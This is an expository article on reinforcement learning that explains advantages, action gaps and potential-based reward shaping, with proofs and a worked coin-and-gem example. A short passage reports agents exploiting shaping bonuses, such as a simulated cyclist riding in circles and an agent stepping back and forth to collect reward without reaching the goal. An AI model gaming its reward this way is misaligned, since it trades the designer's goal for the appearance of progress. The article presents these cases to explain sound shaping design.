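# Advantages and action gaps: what reward shaping leaves fixed in an agent's learned values

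## Values, advantages and action gaps

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the numerical rewards it receives. Most of its methods depend on estimates of how much reward is still to come, either from a given situation or after a given action there. Advantages and action gaps are differences between these estimates. An advantage compares one action with the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation, and an action gap compares two actions.

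Advantages and action gaps began as tools for building and analysing learning algorithms. They matter outside that setting because of reward shaping, which adds extra reward during training to guide the agent. The standard safe way of shaping changes the agent's estimates of future reward but preserves the differences between the estimates for different actions in the same state. Someone trying to infer an agent's priorities from its learned values therefore has reason to look at these differences first.

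### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s,a,s') for getting from state s to state s' by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Some states are terminal, meaning that the agent stays there forever and collects no more reward.

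A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward along one run, with each step of delay costing a factor of γ:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 counts as 5 now, as 4.5 one step later and as 4.05 two steps later.

In a small example, an agent starts at a hub, H, where it can take a coin for a reward of 1, leave with nothing, or walk to a corridor, G, for no immediate reward. Taking the coin or leaving ends the episode. At G, the agent can take a gem for a reward of 5 or leave with nothing, and either choice ends the episode. The environment is deterministic, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The return is 1 for taking the coin and 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for walking to G and taking the gem.

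### From values to advantages

The state value is the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows policy π from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π]

The action value is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows π only afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')]

The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, and its values are written V* and Q*.

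This problem is short enough that we can find the optimal values by working backwards. At G, taking the gem is worth 5 and leaving is worth 0, so V*(G) = 5. At H, taking the coin is worth 1, leaving is worth 0, and walking to G is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if the agent then takes the gem. Walking is best, so V*(H) = 4.5.

The advantage subtracts the state value from the action value:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

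It measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's own behaviour in that state. For the optimal policy the whole problem fits in five rows:

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | V* of the state | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | walk | 0 | G | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| H | coin | 1 | end | 4.5 | 1 | −3.5 |
| H | leave | 0 | end | 4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| G | gem | 5 | end | 5 | 5 | 0 |
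| G | leave | 0 | end | 5 | 0 | −5 |

No entry in the last column is positive, which is true of optimal advantages in general. *Truncating Temporal Differences*, describing an early algorithm, states that they are zero for optimal actions and negative for all others, because no action is better than an optimal one.

The term goes back to Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, where the baseline was slightly different from the modern one. Harmon, Baird and Klopf, in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, describe a learner that stores a value for every state and an advantage for every action, measured relative to the action that currently looks best. Later work mostly compares an action with the policy's average instead. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the advantage as whether an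 action is better or worse than the policy's "default behavior". The two baselines are equal for an optimal policy but can differ for any other, so a reader of older papers should check which one the author uses.

V and Q already contain the differences between actions, but the differences are useful on their own. Dayan and Singh (1995) gave the basic reason in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits*: to improve a policy, one needs to know only how actions compare with each other, not their absolute worth. The differences are also often simpler. In an open grid where every move costs 1 and there is no discounting, the value of a square depends on its distance from the goal and ranges from −1 to minus the longest distance on the map. The optimal advantage of a move does not depend on that distance: it is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for a bump into the outer wall, and −2 for a step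 away.

### Three differences that are easy to confuse

The literature uses "advantage" and "gap" for several comparisons that give the same result in simple cases. The coin-and-gem problem is large enough for their results to differ.

The advantage compares an action's value with the policy's average, so it changes when the policy does. Suppose the agent picks among its three options at H at random, but still takes the gem whenever it reaches G. The action values at H stay at 4.5, 1 and 0, because they depend only on what happens after the first choice. The state value drops to their average, about 1.83. The advantages are now +2.67 for walking, −0.83 for the coin and −1.83 for leaving. Weighted by how often the policy picks each action, advantages always sum to zero, because the state value is the average of the action values under those same weights. The coin's advantage has risen from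 −3.5 to −0.83, although its action value is still 1.

The gap between two named actions is Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). This equals A(s,a) − A(s,b) because the state value cancels, so the gap has no state-value baseline. Walking is worth 3.5 more than the coin whether the agent chooses well at H or at random. The gap is defined for any pair, including two actions that a competent agent would never take. For example, the coin is worth 1 more than leaving.

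The gap in the narrow sense is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, so each state has one: 3.5 at H and 5 at G. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses the term this way. So, in effect, does Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, which considers only two actions. Farahmand wanted to explain why agents often behave almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. The reason is that an agent which picks the action with the highest estimate chooses correctly as soon as its errors are smaller than half the gap. At H, every estimate could be wrong by up to 1.75 and the estimate for walking would still not fall below the estimate for the coin. The narrow gap thus measures how large the errors can be before they can change the agent's choice. It gives no information about the remaining actions.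 If leaving the hub carried a penalty of 100, the narrow gap at H would still be 3.5.

Terminology varies between papers. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) uses "action gap" for the difference in value between the best action and any other, while *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the same quantity a "value gap". This quantity is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. The broadest definition is the most useful for questions about trade-offs, since the two outcomes that interest an observer need not be the agent's top two. "Action gap" will therefore mean the difference in value between any two named actions in one state, and "narrow gap" the difference between the best and second-best actions.

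All of these quantities compare single choices. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. Eating a piece gives a reward of 1 but, half the time, moves the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining gives no reward. They set the numbers so that abstaining is better by a small amount ε, which is how much the agent loses by eating cake once and abstaining ever after. An agent that ate at every opportunity would lose more. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticizes the action gap because it measures the loss from one departure from the optimal action, not the difference between two whole policies.

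### Why designers change the reward

In many tasks the reward comes only at the end, and an untrained agent that acts more or less at random may never reach it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot arm that must reach for, grasp and place an object before it receives any reward. Animal trainers face the same problem, and Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Reward shaping does something similar for a learning algorithm by adding a second reward, F, to the original one.

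The agent may learn to pursue the extra reward instead of the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported the best-known case in 1998. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example. Each step along a line gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect more than 100 this way without ever reaching the goal.

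Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. One assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for each move the discounted change in potential:

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The potential may be any function of the state, provided it is zero at terminal states. In potential-based shaping, an agent that gains a bonus by moving to a state of higher potential loses the same amount, up to discounting, when it returns. In Klassen's example, a potential that rises by 3 per step makes a step forward worth +2 and a step back worth −4. A round trip therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that no other additive bonus is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the MDP.

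In practice the potential is a guess at how promising a state is. One of the potentials in the 1999 experiments, for a grid with a goal in the corner, was minus the number of squares left to cross, divided by 0.8 because an attempted move succeeded about 80 percent of the time. In the coin-and-gem problem, a designer who worried that the agent would settle for the coin before finding the gem might give the corridor a higher potential than the hub. Wiewiora later showed, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that shaping with a potential has the same effect on learning as giving the agent better initial estimates.

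A good potential helps learning, but a poor one may not. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava, where only reaching the goal gave a reward. A potential based on the shortest walkable path made learning faster than no shaping did. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable speed-up and caused more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training. The rule that terminal states have zero potential helps to explain the deaths. These potentials are negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava brings an immediate bonus. Over a whole episode, that bonus gives the agent nothing it would not also get by reaching the goal, but an agent early in training has not learned this. In 20 further runs, agents got a bonus for progress but no penalty for retreat, and none learned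 the task.

Designers also rescale rewards by multiplying all of them by the same positive constant. A coin can count as 1 or as 100, and as long as the gem counts five times as much, the agent's best course of action is the same. Ng and colleagues mention this as a transformation already familiar from utility theory, where the unit of utility is also arbitrary.

Shaping and rescaling do not change the behaviour of an agent that has learned its task perfectly, but they do change its value estimates. Many trained agents contain a critic, a component that estimates state or action values, and an observer with access to the critic can read numbers like those in the table without seeing the reward function. Given 4.5 for walking and 1 for the coin, that observer might say that the agent would give up four and a half coins for the chance to walk to the gem. Yet a different choice of potential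 would have produced different numbers and the same behaviour. The difference of 3.5 does not depend on the potential because, as Schulman and colleagues point out, shaping leaves advantages unchanged, though a change of units would still alter it. What can an observer conclude from such numbers about the trade-offs the agent makes?

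## Why potential-based shaping cancels out of advantages

Potential-based shaping leaves advantages unchanged because it shifts the value of a state and of every action in that state by the same amount. The proof is mostly addition and holds for any policy.

### The bonuses add up to a constant

Take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first shaping bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second comes one step later, so the return counts it at γ times its size, as γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). When we add the two, the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The third bonus, γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), cancels the γ²Φ(s₂) in the same way, and this continues for as long as the run lasts. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps only the two ends are left:

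total bonus = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends at step n, sₙ is terminal and its potential is zero. If the run never ends, γⁿ approaches zero while the potential stays bounded, so the first term also approaches zero. Either way, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀).

The route has dropped out. Every run that starts in s loses the same amount, Φ(s), whatever the agent does along the way (if Φ(s) is negative, every run gains). State values and action values are both averages over such runs, so both fall by Φ(s):

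V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)
Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The prime marks the shaped version. The advantage is the second line minus the first, and Φ(s) cancels:

A′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) − V(s) + Φ(s) = A(s,a)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in s by Φ(s), so the gap between any two actions stays fixed too. Skalse and colleagues state these results in one lemma. Ng and colleagues had already proved the shift in values for optimal policies and remarked that it extends easily to other policies.

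The same holds for optimal values. In any given state, shaping lowers every policy's value by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best policy stays the best. V* and Q* therefore both fall by Φ(s), and their difference, A*, does not change. Skalse and colleagues prove the same shift for "soft" action values, which some algorithms use to reward an agent for keeping its behaviour random as well as for doing the task.

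### The coin and the gem after shaping

Suppose the designer gives the hub a potential of 2 and the corridor a potential of 10, to draw the agent towards the gem. Walking from H to G brings a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Taking the coin leads to a terminal state, so its bonus is 0 − 2 and its reward falls from 1 to −1. The gem's reward falls from 5 to −5, because leaving the corridor subtracts its potential of 10.

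| State | Action | Reward | Shaped reward | Q* | Shaped Q* | A*, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | walk | 0 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| H | coin | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3.5 |
| H | leave | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −4.5 |
| G | gem | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| G | leave | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −5 |

At G, the gem is still the better choice, since −5 beats −10, so V*(G) = −5. At H, walking is still best, so V*(H) = 7 + 0.9 × (−5) = 2.5. Shaping has reversed the ranking of the two states. The corridor was worth more than the hub before, 5 against 4.5, and is now worth far less, −5 against 2.5. The values of walking and of the coin have changed from 4.5 and 1 to 2.5 and −1, so they no longer show how many coins walking is worth, but the gap between them is still 3.5.

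The same holds for the agent that picks at random at H and takes the gem whenever it reaches G. Shaping lowers the average of its three action values at H by 2, from about 1.83 to about −0.17, but the advantage of walking stays at 2.67.

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) consider using the optimal state values as the potential, as Ng and colleagues had suggested. Each action's shaped reward is then its optimal advantage, which is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. In the example, Φ(H) = 4.5 and Φ(G) = 5, so the shaped rewards are 0 for walking, −3.5 for the coin, −4.5 for leaving the hub, 0 for the gem and −5 for leaving the corridor. The table of optimal advantages can therefore serve as a reward function for the task, one under which every state has an optimal value of zero and an agent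 that maximizes only its next reward acts optimally.

### What else leaves advantages alone

Shaping never changes an advantage, and neither does one other kind of change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, or redistribution over next states. If two reward functions give the same advantages, they can differ only by these two kinds of change.

Redistribution is any change to the reward that leaves the expected reward of every action in every state the same. It arises when an action can lead to more than one state. Suppose the path to the corridor were unreliable, so that walking reached G half the time and otherwise ended the episode. A designer could add −10 to the reward for arriving and +10 to the reward for failing. These additions average to zero, so the action values don't change, because the reward affects them only through each action's expected reward. Redistribution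 also includes arbitrary changes to the reward for moves that cannot happen, because these moves have zero probability and don't affect the average.

With that addition the converse is true. In a fixed MDP, two rewards with the same advantages under a given policy differ only by potential-based shaping and redistribution. The proof constructs the potential:

1. Call the rewards R₁ and R₂, with values V₁ and V₂, and set Φ(s) = V₁(s) − V₂(s). Both values are zero at terminal states, so this is an admissible potential.
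2. Shape R₁ with Φ. Its action values become Q₁ − Φ, which is (A₁ + V₁) − (V₁ − V₂), or A₁ + V₂. The advantages are equal by assumption, so this is A₂ + V₂, which is Q₂.
3. The shaped R₁ and R₂ now have identical action values. Rearranging the definition of Q gives the expected reward of an action as Q(s,a) minus γ times the expected value of the next state. That expression is the same for both rewards, so they can differ only by redistribution.

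The first step, applied to the table's two reward columns, gives 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 at the hub and 5 − (−5) = 10 at the corridor, which are the potentials the designer chose. The same argument works for optimal advantages, because any policy that is optimal for one reward is also optimal for the other.

The original example is deterministic, so redistribution cannot change any reward the agent could receive. A designer can still freely set five rewards and two potentials. An observer who knows the advantages therefore knows three independent facts about the rewards: two gaps at the hub and one at the corridor. The observer cannot tell from these whether the gem's reward is 5 or −5.

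The converse makes precise the claim that advantages contain everything that shaping leaves fixed. Two reward functions belong to the same family if shaping and redistribution turn one into the other. They have the same advantage table exactly when they belong to the same family. Any quantity that is constant within every family can therefore be computed from the advantages, given the MDP and the policy.

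Shaping doesn't change the difference in return between two policies with the same starting state, because it lowers both returns equally. The difference can be calculated from advantages alone, since the second policy's return minus the first's is the discounted sum of the advantages of the second policy's actions, measured against the first policy. For example, an agent that walks to the corridor and then leaves empty-handed gets 0, which is 4.5 less than the optimum. Its advantages against the optimal policy are 0 for the walk and −5 one step later, and 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. A state value varies within a family, so it can't be calculated from the advantages.

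The converse concerns the sizes of advantages. A wider class of reward changes keeps the optimal policy but can change those sizes. For example, if the gem were worth 6 instead of 5, the agent would still walk, but the action gap would be 4.4.

Identical advantages guarantee identical optimal behaviour only while the MDP stays fixed. Suppose someone repairs the unreliable path, so that walking always reaches G. With the original reward, walking is now worth 4.5. With the redistributed reward, it is worth −10 + 4.5 = −5.5, and the agent takes the coin. The two rewards had identical advantages before the repair and now lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities change, the original reward can be redistributed to give that action any expected reward in the new environment. Advantages computed in one environment thus guarantee nothing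 about those actions in the other. This result requires a reward that can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, redistribution cannot change anything, and only shaping can change the reward while preserving the advantages.

### Continuous states and actions

The results so far assume a finite number of states and actions, which rules out a robot arm with continuous joint angles. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends them to general spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Its rewards depend on the state, the action and the time step, but not on the next state, so redistribution does not arise.

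They show that a reward, taken alone, gives every action an advantage of zero under every policy exactly when it is a potential-shaping term. If the reward is a shaping term, working backwards from the last step shows that each state's value is the same however the agent behaves, so every advantage is zero. Conversely, if all advantages are zero, the reward for an action equals the value of the current state minus the expected value of the next, which is a shaping term with the value (up to its sign) as the potential.

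The bonuses in the coin-and-gem example are such a reward. Without the coin and the gem, the agent would get −2 for taking either exit from the hub, 7 for walking, and −10 for either action in the corridor. Walking therefore gives a return of 7 + 0.9 × (−10) = −2, the same as either exit. In both the hub and the corridor, all available actions have equal returns, so their advantages are zero. Under a fixed policy, the advantages for a sum of two rewards are the sums of the advantages for each, so adding a reward of this kind to a real task adds zero to every entry in the table.

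Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also treat the case in which the advantages vanish only along the paths that a particular policy takes. The reward is then a shaping term plus arbitrary values in the places the policy never visits. For the same reason, an observer who checks a critic only on an agent's usual route cannot learn how much the agent values the coin if the agent never takes it.

### The same offset during training

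The proofs apply to exact values, but a critic's values are estimates, and an observer may inspect them before training has finished. For one important class of learners, the offset is still exact throughout training.

Wiewiora compares two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step it moves one entry by a fraction α of the error

r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a),

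where max Q(s′,·) is the highest estimate in the next state. The first agent receives shaping bonuses. The second receives none, but its initial estimates in each state are higher than the first agent's by Φ(s). Suppose that both go through the same sequence of experiences. The bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's error. The second agent's error contains the same two terms, because its estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s′) and its estimate for the current state is higher by Φ(s). The errors are equal, so the agents make the same correction, and the tables still differ by exactly Φ(s) when the next experience arrives.

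In the example, suppose the shaped agent starts with zeros everywhere, the other agent starts with 2 for each action at the hub and 10 for each action in the corridor, and α is 0.5. When both walk, the shaped agent has an error of 7 and raises its estimate from 0 to 3.5. The other agent has an error of 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 and raises its estimate from 2 to 5.5. If both learn the task fully, the shaped agent's estimate will settle at 2.5 and the other's at 4.5.

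For the two agents to have the same experiences, they must also choose actions in the same way. Wiewiora introduces the advantage-based policy, whose choice probabilities depend only on the differences between action values in a state, so adding the same constant to all of them has no effect. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value, is advantage-based. So is the ε-greedy policy, which does the same except for an occasional random action. A softmax policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of β times their value, also qualifies, because adding a constant multiplies every exponential by the same factor. These three cover nearly all the policies in common use. An agent that gave up whenever its estimated value fell below zero would not qualify, because it would abandon the corridor after shaping but not before.

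An advantage-based agent's behaviour thus carries no information about the potential, even during learning. But Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to arbitrary learning rules or to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others. Shaping leaves the final advantages unchanged but does not ensure that an agent reaches them, and the initial estimates can considerably affect how fast it learns. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as the potential, which should be the best guidance available. Agents whose estimates all started at 0 converged quickly, while those whose estimates all started at 1 or all at −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

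### When the cancellation fails

The sum telescopes because the potential the agent gains on arriving in a state equals the potential it loses on leaving, once that loss is discounted at the agent's own rate. Several common practices break this equality.

Shaping subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves that state, but the agent never leaves a terminal state. Suppose a designer thinks holding a coin is good and gives the terminal state after the coin a potential of 4. The coin's shaped value rises by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, from −1 to 2.6. Walking is still worth 2.5, so the agent now prefers the coin. This is why terminal potentials must be zero. Bahrpeyma, who credits the point to 2017 work by Grześ, notes that the original 1999 theorem covered tasks without an end and that episodic tasks need this extra condition. Müller and Kudenko also apply the condition to training runs that the software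 cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

A designer who writes the potential by hand can easily set it to zero at terminal states, but a learned potential will not generally be zero there. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train a potential on the judgements of a model that looks at pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal. They overwrite the potential with zero at terminal states. At other states they keep it below 0.9, so that the reward of 1 for reaching the goal stays positive after shaping. The potential of 10 in the coin-and-gem example breaks this second rule, which is why taking the gem gives a shaped reward of −5. This does not affect the advantages, but it may well discourage an agent from taking the gem early in training.

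**A constant reward per step.** Designers often subtract a small amount at every step to make an agent hurry. In a task that never ends, this is a harmless shift of the whole scale. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). For −1 per step and γ = 0.9, that potential is 10 in every state, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.

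In an episodic task the potential has to drop to zero at the end, so true shaping would subtract 10 from the last reward instead of 1. A flat −1 per step is therefore a different change. In the example, it makes the coin worth 0 and leaving the hub worth −1. Taking the gem is worth 4, so walking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. The gap between walking and leaving shrinks from 4.5 to 3.6, and the gap between walking and the coin from 3.5 to 2.6, because the route to the gem takes one step more than either exit and so incurs one more penalty. The coin is still worth 1 more than leaving because those two episodes are the same length. At −4 per step, the gap between walking and the coin would be −0.1 and the agent would take the coin. An observer comparing two critics should therefore check whether one of the agents trained with a step penalty, even a small one.

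In 2003, Wiewiora and two co-authors extended shaping to potentials that depend on the action, so that a designer can recommend actions as well as states. The potential becomes Φ(s,a) and the bonus becomes γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), where a′ is the agent's next action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the sum of these bonuses still telescopes, but leaves −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions in the same state. The action gaps therefore change by design. With a potential of 4 on walking from the hub and zero elsewhere, the critic's learned values are 0.5 for walking and 1 for the coin. To behave optimally, the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses, which restores the values to 4.5 and 1. An observer who read the critic without knowing about this correction would conclude that the agent prefers the coin,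 even though it walks to the gem.

**Potentials that change during training.** Many current methods revise the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the bonus is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), which uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. The sum of the bonuses from time t then telescopes to −Φₜ(s), so the values at time t are the original values minus Φₜ(s). As long as the potential depends only on the state, the action gaps at each moment are unchanged.

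In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning an action-dependent potential from arbitrary advice. They assumed that the potential left over was the initial one, so starting it at zero would make any correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues show that the remainder is actually the current potential, which stops being zero once learning begins. They tested this on a grid of four squares with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The corrected method settled on the shortest path, but the uncorrected one never did, even with more exploration. With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues recommend instead leaving the reward alone and adding a temporary bias to the agent's choices. This also helps anyone studying the agent's values, because the critic's values are then unshaped.

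A changing potential can distort a gap, even if it depends only on the state, when a critic's estimates for the two actions date from different times. Suppose the critic last updated its estimate for the coin when Φ(H) was 2, and its estimate for walking after Φ(H) had risen to 3. Its estimates would be −1 for the coin and 1.5 for walking, a gap of 2.5 instead of the true 3.5. This can happen because many agents learn from a replay buffer, which stores past experiences with the rewards computed at the time. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of refreshing those rewards. Updating only the potential of the state the agent entered breaks the telescoping sum, while recomputing both potentials with the latest version gives ordinary shaping with a fixed potential until the next revision. Müller and Kudenko do the latter in their image-based method, recomputing the shaping rewards in the buffer each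 time they retrain the potential. The critic still needs time to learn from the new rewards, so a gap read just after a revision may mix the old potential with the new.

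## Reward units and ratios of gaps

The gap of 3.5 between walking and the coin is the same for every choice of potential, but its size depends on the unit in which the designer wrote the rewards. Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c. Every return then grows by the factor c, because each term in the sum does. Values are average returns, so they grow by c too, and so do the differences between them:

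A′(s,a) = cQ(s,a) − cV(s) = cA(s,a)

Optimal advantages also scale by c, since a positive c keeps the ranking of policies. Multiplying the rewards by 100, so that the coin gives 100 and the gem 500, raises the gap between walking and the coin from 3.5 to 350 without changing behaviour. An observer who reads 350 from one critic and 3.5 from another therefore can't tell from those numbers which agent has the stronger preference.

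"Soft" values, which also count a reward for random behaviour, don't follow this rule, because multiplying the task's rewards doesn't scale the reward for randomness. With an inverse temperature of 1, the soft value of walking is 4.51 and that of the coin is 1. If the designer divides both rewards by ten, the coin's soft value falls to 0.1, but walking's falls only to 0.88 because walking still leads to a state where the agent can get a reward for choosing at random. Scaling the reward for randomness by the same factor would restore the rule.

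### Ratios of levels and ratios of differences

Dividing one gap by another removes the unit. If the designer rescales by c and then shapes with Φ, each action value becomes cQ(s,a) − Φ(s). For three actions a, b and d in the same state,

(Q′(s,a) − Q′(s,b)) / (Q′(s,d) − Q′(s,b)) = c(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / c(Q(s,d) − Q(s,b))

Subtracting action values removes Φ, and dividing one gap by another removes c. The order of shaping and rescaling does not matter, since shaping with Φ and then rescaling by c is the same as rescaling by c and then shaping with cΦ. The only requirement is that the gap in the denominator is not zero.

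At the hub, with the potentials of 2 and 10 used before:

| Rewards | Q*(walk) | Q*(coin) | Q*(leave) | walk / coin | (walk − leave) / (coin − leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Times 100 | 450 | 100 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Shaped | 2.5 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Shaped, then times 100 | 250 | −100 | −200 | −2.5 | 4.5 |

The two ratios agree in the first two rows only because leaving is worth zero there. Rescaling alone doesn't change a ratio of levels, but shaping does. With a potential of Φ(H) at the hub, the ratio of walking's value to the coin's is 1 + 3.5/(1 − Φ(H)), so a designer could give it any value except 1 without changing what the agent does. Shaping doesn't change ratios of advantages, because an advantage is already a difference.

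### Values as an interval scale

In measurement theory, an interval scale is one whose zero and unit are both conventions. Temperature is the usual example. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, considers a warming from 1°C to 11°C. The increase is 1,000 percent in Celsius, 53 percent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 percent in kelvin, because a percentage increase is relative to the starting temperature, which each scale measures from its own zero. Ratios of differences don't depend on the scale. If the temperature then rises by another 5°C, the first rise is twice the second on all three scales.

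Gao, an economist, turns this into a general criterion. A model usually allows several equivalent descriptions of the same situation, and a researcher picks one by fixing a zero and a unit, which economists call a normalisation. A quantity is free of the normalisation only if it has the same value in every equivalent description. If it varies, the model and the data cannot determine it, and any single number the researcher reports depends partly on the description chosen. In a standard model of yes-or-no choices, for example, ratios of coefficients stay the same, while levels of utility and percentage changes in utility vary. Ratios that involve the constant term also vary, because shifting the zero changes the constant.

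For a fixed MDP, two rewards are equivalent descriptions of an agent's values if shaping and rescaling can turn one into the other. A ratio of gaps passes Gao's test, but a single gap fails because it changes with the scale factor c. A quantity must pass this test to be measurable, but passing isn't sufficient, because the observer still needs a way to observe the gaps.

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports treating these rewards as equivalent. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries over whole runs, such as whether it prefers the coin for certain or some chance of the gem. Knowing all these preferences would determine the reward only up to three changes: rescaling, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and arbitrary changes to the reward for moves the agent can never reach. None of these changes affects a gap ratio in a state the agent can reach, so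 the preferences determine those ratios. In the example, the agent is indifferent between taking the coin and a lottery with a 1/4.5 chance (about 22 percent) of the run to the gem and otherwise leaving with nothing.

A gap ratio is very sensitive to small changes when its denominator is close to zero. If the coin were worth 0.01, the ratio would be 450, and if it were worth 0.02, the ratio would be 225, although both agents treat the coin as almost worthless next to the gem. Gao describes the same effect in models that fix the unit by dividing by one chosen coefficient. As that coefficient approaches zero, nearly identical sets of coefficients can become arbitrarily different after the division. Dividing by the length of the whole coefficient vector avoids this. Gaps of 4.5 and 0.01 become about 1 and 0.002, and gaps of 4.5 and 0.02 become about 1 and 0.004. With only two gaps, dividing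 by the larger one works nearly as well.

### One state, several states, several agents

A designer can choose the potential of each state separately, so each state has its own zero point, but all states share one unit because rescaling multiplies every reward by the same constant.

A gap ratio within one state therefore needs no further convention. The unit also cancels when the gaps come from two states of the same agent. The gem is worth 5 more than leaving the corridor, and the coin is worth 1 more than leaving the hub, so the ratio is 5. After shaping, the gaps are −5 − (−10) = 5 and −1 − (−2) = 1, so the ratio is unchanged. The observer must subtract within each state before dividing. The gem's value at the corridor minus the coin's value at the hub is meaningless, because shaping changes it from 4 to −4.

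A ratio across states also needs a convention about time. The gem's advantage over leaving is 5 when measured from the corridor and 4.5 when measured from the hub, one step earlier. Either is reasonable, but an observer should state which one applies.

Comparing gaps between two agents requires a common unit, which the agents' values do not provide. Suppose a second agent's gem gives 10 and its coin gives 1, so that its gaps to leaving at the hub are 9 for the gem and 1 for the coin, instead of the first agent's 4.5 and 1. If we set the coin's gap to 1 for both agents, the second agent appears to care twice as much about the gem and equally about the coin. If we set the gem's gap to 1 for both, it appears to care equally about the gem and half as much about the coin. Economists have the same problem comparing utility between people. But we can compare the ratios of the gaps, 4.5 and 9, because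 they have no unit, and they show that the second agent values the gem more highly relative to the coin under either convention.

### Clipping and squashing

Several common training techniques resemble rescaling but do not multiply every reward by the same constant. The simplest is reward clipping. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), high scores in Atari games range from 10 to 89 million, which makes it hard to train on all the games with the same settings. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) addressed this by setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, but noted that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

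With this rule, the coin and the gem both give 1. Walking is worth 0.9 and the coin is worth 1, so the gap ratio falls from 4.5 to 0.9 and the agent takes the coin. A critic trained this way is accurate for the clipped task, but its gap ratios give no information about the designer's original rewards.

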